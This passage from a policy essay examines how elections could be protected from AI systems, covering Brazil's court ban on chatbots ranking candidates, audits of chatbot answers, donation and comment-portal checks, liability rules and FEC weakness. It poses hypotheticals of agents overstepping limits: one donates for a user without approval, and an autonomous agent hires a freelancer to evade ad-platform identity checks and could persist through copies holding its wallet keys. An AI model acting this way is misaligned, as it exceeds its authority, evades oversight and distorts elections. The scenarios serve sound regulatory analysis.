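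TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bars companies that offer AI systems from letting them rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates or parties, even if the user asks. The systems also may not give opinions about candidates or parties, recommend a vote, or favour anyone directly or indirectly. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the judges approved this unanimously on March 2 to keep algorithms out of voters' decisions. In Brazil, the company behind the Ohio user's agent would probably break the rule if the agent told her which candidate to support. It would presumably also break it if the agent chose a candidate for a donation, since the agent would have to put that candidate ahead of the others.

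The resolution sets no specific penalty for breaking this rule. Fernando Neisser, an election lawyer, explains in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that the court can fill in the details of laws passed by Congress but cannot create new penalties. A judge can still order a company to comply and fine it for each day it doesn't. Neisser says the court can get content taken down in an hour or two, partly because it has had agreements with social media companies since 2018. In March it had no such relationship with OpenAI.

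The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini were all still ranking candidates in April, when the news agency AFP asked them for the best ones. ChatGPT listed Tarcísio de Freitas among the "technically" best options, although he had ruled out running. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ranked between second and fifth, while his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates.

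The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) ran a larger test, reported in *Boca de IA* (2026). It asked seven chatbots questions such as "who should I vote for?" in March, before the court published the rule, and again in May. The table gives the share of answers that ranked candidates.

| Chatbot | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
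| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The rule probably did not cause the increase. Each chatbot answered only about eleven of these questions, so a single answer changes its score by about nine points. Meta had also replaced its model in April, and the old one had refused election questions. Without Meta AI, the average would have fallen from 77% to 74%.

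ITS Rio also counted any ordering of candidates as a ranking, whatever its basis. In one answer it reproduces, Claude declined to say who was best and then summarized the polls, as newspapers do every day, starting with Lula. The institute acknowledges that the rule's four verbs are unclear and that no court had yet interpreted them.

Officials judged the chatbots much more favorably. On September 2 the TSE's disinformation unit told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked for recommendations, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The same article cites a new study of eight chatbots that suggests otherwise. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that an August study by the campaign group Eko also found chatbots suggesting candidates.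 The testers used different questions at different times, but they also seem to have disagreed about what the rule forbids. *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* (Nascimento, 2026) argued that Brazil had the ban but lacked public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. If the court had published a set of questions with examples of legal and illegal answers, companies would at least have known what standard to meet.

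The court relied instead on the companies' own plans. TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (July 2026) set terms and deadlines for these plans, and *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms filed documents. Some of the documents described ways to avoid recommending a vote. Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* reports that prosecutors opened an inquiry into whether AI companies were breaking the rules.

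By the first round on October 4, chatbots generally avoided telling people how to vote, according to a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. But when their answers named both leading candidates, they named Lula first 98.7% of the time. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. The rule also leaves open whether this ordering counts as "prioritizing" a candidate.

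The one large penalty involving a chatbot came from a different rule, which requires equal treatment of candidates. Lula's campaign complained that WhatsApp users could use Meta AI to make campaign images for Bolsonaro but not for Lula. On October 15, ten days before the runoff, a judge ordered Meta to apply identical criteria to both men or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day (Savarese, 2026, *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta*). The order also covered advertisements and the reach of posts. Meta's data later showed that Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other before Meta made corrections.

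In November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.5 million) for complying late and only in part. Meta takes in that much revenue in less than five minutes. TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) charges 500,000 reais a day for three days and 1 million a day for six. It does not find that Meta meant to help either candidate, because the fast procedure left no room for the evidence needed to show that. Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026) reports that the money goes to a public fund for political parties.

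No company appears to have paid a penalty for recommending a candidate. The Meta case suggests that the court could have acted on such a complaint within days, but would have had to rely on the company's own figures. The case also shows that a chatbot can help one side without recommending anybody if it refuses political requests unevenly.

### What AI companies forbid

AI companies have their own rules on political use, and some are stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that users may not use the company's products for political campaigning or lobbying. It defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Nobody may use the products to automate campaign outreach, choose which voters receive a message or run a public chatbot for a campaign. OpenAI also forbids individually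 tailored campaign messages even if a human reviews each one, which is stricter than requiring human approval.

The exceptions cover much of a campaign's office work. Staff and volunteers may use ChatGPT to summarize polls, plan events, analyse data and draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to turn that speech into 5,000 personalized emails. A single leaflet is harder to classify, because OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "scaled".

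The policy would not clearly stop either of the Ohio agent's acts. A $50 donation is not a message. The letter to her representative might be lobbying, but the article on campaigning doesn't define lobbying, and OpenAI probably didn't mean to stop constituents from writing to their representatives.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Its usage policy once prohibited campaign and lobbying content in general, but the version that took effect in September 2025 allows more political work and focuses its restrictions on deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. A campaign that wanted to write a leaflet could therefore choose a supplier whose rules allow it.

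A company can enforce its policy quickly because it can restrict an account without going to court. But outsiders cannot see how often it does so, and it can change the policy at any time. Even careful reviewers could also disagree about whether an answer favours a candidate, as ITS Rio and the TSE's staff did. A legislature that wanted consistent enforcement would do better to ask companies to check facts, such as who received a payment.

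### Ballots and donations

Voting is the easiest activity to control because voters have to prove who they are. According to an international affairs bulletin by the TSE (2026), Brazil's biometric register covers about 95% of voters, and its voting machines have run without any network connection since 1996. An AI agent has no fingerprint to present and no way to access the machines. American checks are looser, but an operator would still need a false identity for every extra vote. These checks require little extra effort from honest voters, though people without the right documents can lose their vote. The checks do not stop people from voting as a chatbot advises.

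A donation platform has much less information. It can check that the card number, billing address and name match, which would catch a crude attempt to invent donors. It cannot tell whether the cardholder or her AI agent filled in the form, because both send the same details. Banks know who their customers are, but they see a payment to ActBlue and have no record of how the customer chose the candidate.

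Agents could identify themselves. In 2025 Visa announced a system in which approved shopping agents attach a digital signature to their requests, so that merchants can tell them from other automated traffic. A fundraising site that received such a signature could separately ask the cardholder to approve the donation, showing the candidate and the amount. That would have stopped the Ohio donation, and it would take a willing donor a few seconds. But an agent that doesn't sign its requests looks like an ordinary browser. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent this way, which Perplexity disputed.

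A platform could try to detect unsigned agents from how they type and click, but most of the donations it flagged would be legal. Suppose a platform handles a million donations, and agents made 1,000 of them without approval. Its software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 illegal donations and 9,990 legal ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. The platform could reasonably ask all 10,940 donors to confirm by text message, but it could not reasonably report them to the authorities.

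Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks. An exchange that turns bitcoin into dollars must normally identify its customer, but a freelancer or a small website selling advertising space might take payment straight from an agent's wallet without asking who sent it.

### Companies, lobbyists and comments

Company registers could make it harder to hide an AI-run company. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity. The check is free and takes most people a few minutes. If American states copied these rules, Quill could not exist without a named person for investigators to question.

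But Quill could pay someone $200 a month to sign whatever its model proposed, as it could with human approval of its payments. Limiting how many companies one person may front would make this more expensive. Ireland, for example, generally allows 25 directorships. Founders could also register their company somewhere with weaker rules, so a ban on political money should require any company that gives to name the person responsible, wherever it was formed. The name still would not show whether that person made the decision.

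Lobbying registers detect even less, because they record only what lobbyists choose to report. If Congress counted messages as well as working hours, an official could check a group's report against the number of messages congressional offices received from it. Groups that already file reports would only need to count their messages. Someone who lobbied through thousands of separate email accounts would escape detection unless the messages could be linked in some other way.

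Comment portals can check commenters before accepting their messages. The simplest method is to send a code to the commenter's phone or email, which makes it harder to use a stranger's name but not to use a made-up one with its own email address. A stronger method is the "personhood credential" that Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, a digital token that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who. Each issuer would give a person only one, so a commenter could stay anonymous but couldn't pose as a thousand people. She could still give the token to her AI agent, however. People without a phone or identity documents would need another way to comment, such as on paper.

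Officials can check a random sample of comments, provided the people they contact have to answer. Suppose 10% of the names on 20,000 comments are fake. If officials pick 100 comments at random and set aside any whose author doesn't confirm it, the chance that the sample contains no fakes is about 0.003%. If they write to people afterwards and only five reply, as happened in Los Angeles, the chance of missing every fake is 59%, even if the people behind the fakes are as likely to reply as anyone else.

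### What developers and deployers can see

Unlike the donation platform, the company that runs an agent can know what the user asked for, which candidates the agent considered and whether anyone approved the payment. It could block fundraising pages until the user confirms, much as Muse's Sentinel program already checks what Muse sends out. The company could also keep a log, which investigators could use to establish whether the Ohio user had asked for a donation or only for groceries.

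Such logs are sensitive because they show people's politics. A company could store only the recipient, the amount, the approval and the instruction that led to the payment, and delete these records after the period in which the authorities may bring a case. That period is generally five years in American campaign finance cases, which is a long time to keep a record of somebody's political choices. Hackers might try to steal the records, and divorce lawyers might seek them as evidence.

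Refusals can also harm users. To avoid a fine, a company might block every political request, which would prevent a blind user from having her agent fill in a donation form for a candidate she had chosen.

Identifiers would help officials connect an AI system's actions to a company. Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that each running copy of an AI system could carry an ID linked to information such as who operates it. If one customer used agents with IDs to send a legislator 10,000 letters, the legislator's office could see that they all came from the same customer of the same firm. The customer's name could stay secret unless an investigator obtained a court order.

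Developers cannot enforce a ban on models that people run themselves. Anyone can download an openly released model, and its developer then has no logs of its use and no way to switch it off. The user can also remove the model's refusals. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Donation platforms and comment portals could still catch such a user, which is a good reason not to rely on developers alone.

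Hosting abroad is a smaller problem when the host is a large company. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court blocked the social network X, which had defied its orders. X complied after about five weeks, naming a legal representative and paying its fines, but millions of Brazilians lost access in the meantime. Someone running a small server in a country that doesn't cooperate has no Brazilian business to lose. If authorities blocked the server's address, the operator could rent another the same day.

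### Who would be punished?

Since no court can punish an AI system, legislators must decide who is liable for its acts and what the authorities must prove. Under *strict liability*, a person is liable even if she was careful and didn't know what the system was doing. Under a *knowledge standard*, the authorities must prove that she knew.

Strict liability would be harsh on users like the one in Ohio, who would owe a fine for a donation she discovered the next morning. A pure knowledge standard would be too lenient, because people could avoid liability by telling their agents to do as they see fit and never checking what they did. A sensible compromise would let a user cancel an unapproved donation within 30 days without penalty, but hold her responsible if she saw the notice and did nothing.

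The deployer is a better target for strict liability. It can add an approval step for all its users, it has the logs, and it usually has money. But if it were liable for every illegal donation, it would have a strong reason to block legal ones too. The law could exempt a deployer from liability if it shows that it obtained a valid approval and kept a record of it. OpenAI and Meta develop and deploy their own agents, so they could not shift the blame to anyone else.

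A developer that only releases a model might still be liable if it designed the model to steer money to a candidate or advertised it for illegal donations. Making the developer strictly liable for whatever other people did with the model would probably end open releases, a large loss for the sake of preventing some campaign contributions.

Recipients of illegal donations from AI agents should have to return the money once they learn where it came from. Fining them even if they didn't know would invite sabotage, since a rival could have agents send a campaign a hundred illegal donations and then report the campaign. A treasurer who ignored obvious warning signs would deserve less sympathy, and the rules on foreign money already treat such treasurers as if they knew.

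The size of the penalty matters as much as who pays it. Suppose a company secretly uses an agent to give $100,000 and believes the gift is worth that much to it. If the authorities catch one such gift in ten, the fine must exceed $1 million for the expected fine to outweigh the benefit. Barry Zekelman's penalty for the steel company's donation was smaller than the gift. Even a large fine would do little to deter a company like Quill if it kept few assets or moved them abroad, so the people who knowingly set it up would have to be liable too.

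### Agents that obey the law

Another approach, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is to build agents that refuse to break the law. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey their principals completely and will commit crimes for them if they can get away with it. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison. Replacing her with an obedient agent would remove that check on her employer.

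O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law could punish the employer instead, but they doubt this would be enough. The employer may be hard to find or too poor to pay, and some harms are too serious to deal with afterwards. They therefore want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, which would make an agent a "legal actor" but not a legal person. Developers would train agents to obey a broad set of laws, and governments could require proof of this before anyone used an agent in a sensitive job.

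Such an agent could follow a ban on political activity if the rule depended on facts it could check. Before making a payment, it would need to check whether the recipient was a campaign and whether its user had approved that recipient and amount, which it could do in a second. Under a rule against "undue influence", it would have to guess which actions were banned. The verbs in the Brazilian rule would not be much clearer. An agent told never to "prioritize" a candidate might refuse to list the candidates at all.

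Making AI agents follow the law is difficult both legally and technically. Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and it is unclear how to apply knowledge or intent to software. A legal duty placed on the agent itself might also conflict with Utah's ban on AI personhood. Developers can't yet guarantee that a model will follow a rule in every situation, especially when breaking the rule would help it complete its task. And someone who wants an agent that will break the law can retrain an open model to do so. Law-following agents would therefore mainly prevent unintended violations by ordinary users, which may well be most violations.

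### The Federal Election Commission

In the United States, the FEC would normally handle civil enforcement of a federal ban on AI donations, but it is badly placed to do so. One party may hold at most three of its six seats, and the agency needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, and by that October only two commissioners remained. Without four members, the staff can still publish campaign reports and receive complaints, but the commission cannot vote to pursue those complaints.

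Enforcement cases pile up when the agency lacks a quorum. It lacked one for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, and by the end more than 400 cases were waiting. Long delays can prevent enforcement because a case must be brought within five years.

Even with a quorum, the commission often deadlocks because the parties' appointees split evenly. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, calculated in 2017 that the share of enforcement votes ending in deadlock had risen from 2.9% in 2006 to 30% in 2016. A dispute about whether a company or its software had made a donation would be new, technical and probably partisan, so another even split would be likely.

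The Justice Department can also prosecute people who knowingly and willfully break campaign law, whatever the FEC does. If the FEC fails to act on a complaint, the person who made it can sue the agency, and sometimes the alleged violator. But courts have often refused to review a dismissal when commissioners cite their discretion over which cases to pursue.

Congress could also let state attorneys general or rival candidates enforce the ban by going straight to court, though rivals would be tempted to sue for publicity. Brazil's electoral court shows how much faster a single powerful body can act. But Americans might not want judges to have that much control over a campaign, and the Meta case moved quickly partly because the procedure excluded expert evidence. Because the FEC is weak, it makes most sense to put the main checks on the platforms that handle the money, so that they stop illegal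 payments before anyone has to investigate them.

### One violation from act to penalty

Suppose Congress has banned AI systems from spending their own resources on elections and made it illegal to knowingly help them do so. An agent that sells programming work has $80,000 in its cryptocurrency wallet. In September it decides to spend $50,000 on online advertisements against a House candidate who wants to regulate AI.

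The large advertising platforms ask American political advertisers for proof of identity, which the agent doesn't have. It hires a freelancer in Tampa by email, pays her $500 and sends her the $50,000 in cryptocurrency. She converts the money at an exchange, verifies her identity with the platform and buys the advertisements. They run for three weeks with her name on them.

The candidate's staff notice that an unknown person is spending $50,000 on the race, and they complain to the FEC in October. The freelancer gets 15 days to reply. By then the election is a week away, and any effect the advertisements would have has already happened.

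If the FEC has four commissioners and they agree to investigate, they can demand records from the exchange. The records show that the money came from a wallet, and the blockchain shows that the same wallet also pays a server company in another country. If that company cooperates, it may identify the man who rented the first server two years earlier. He says he set up the agent as an experiment and forgot about it.

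The freelancer is the easiest person to penalize. Under current law, the civil penalty for a violation that was not knowing and willful can reach about $25,000 or the amount involved, whichever is larger, so she could owe $50,000. If the new ban requires knowledge, the FEC would have to show she knew her client was software. It may fail to do so, because the emails were polite and signed "Alex". Strict liability would make her pay even if she believed Alex was a person, though she earned only $500.

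The man who set up the agent could be liable if the law requires operators to keep control of agents that can hold money. Otherwise he has probably done nothing illegal, because he didn't choose the candidate or know about the advertisements. The server company can shut the agent down, but the remaining $29,500 stays in the wallet unless someone finds the keys. If a copy of the agent has those keys, it can carry on from another server.

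The advertising platform had the best chance to prevent this. If the ban had required the platform to ask political advertisers where their money came from, the freelancer would have had to name Alex, and the platform could have refused the advertisements until Alex proved his identity. She could have lied and said the money was hers, but then she would have known she was breaking the law, and the FEC would have had a much easier case.
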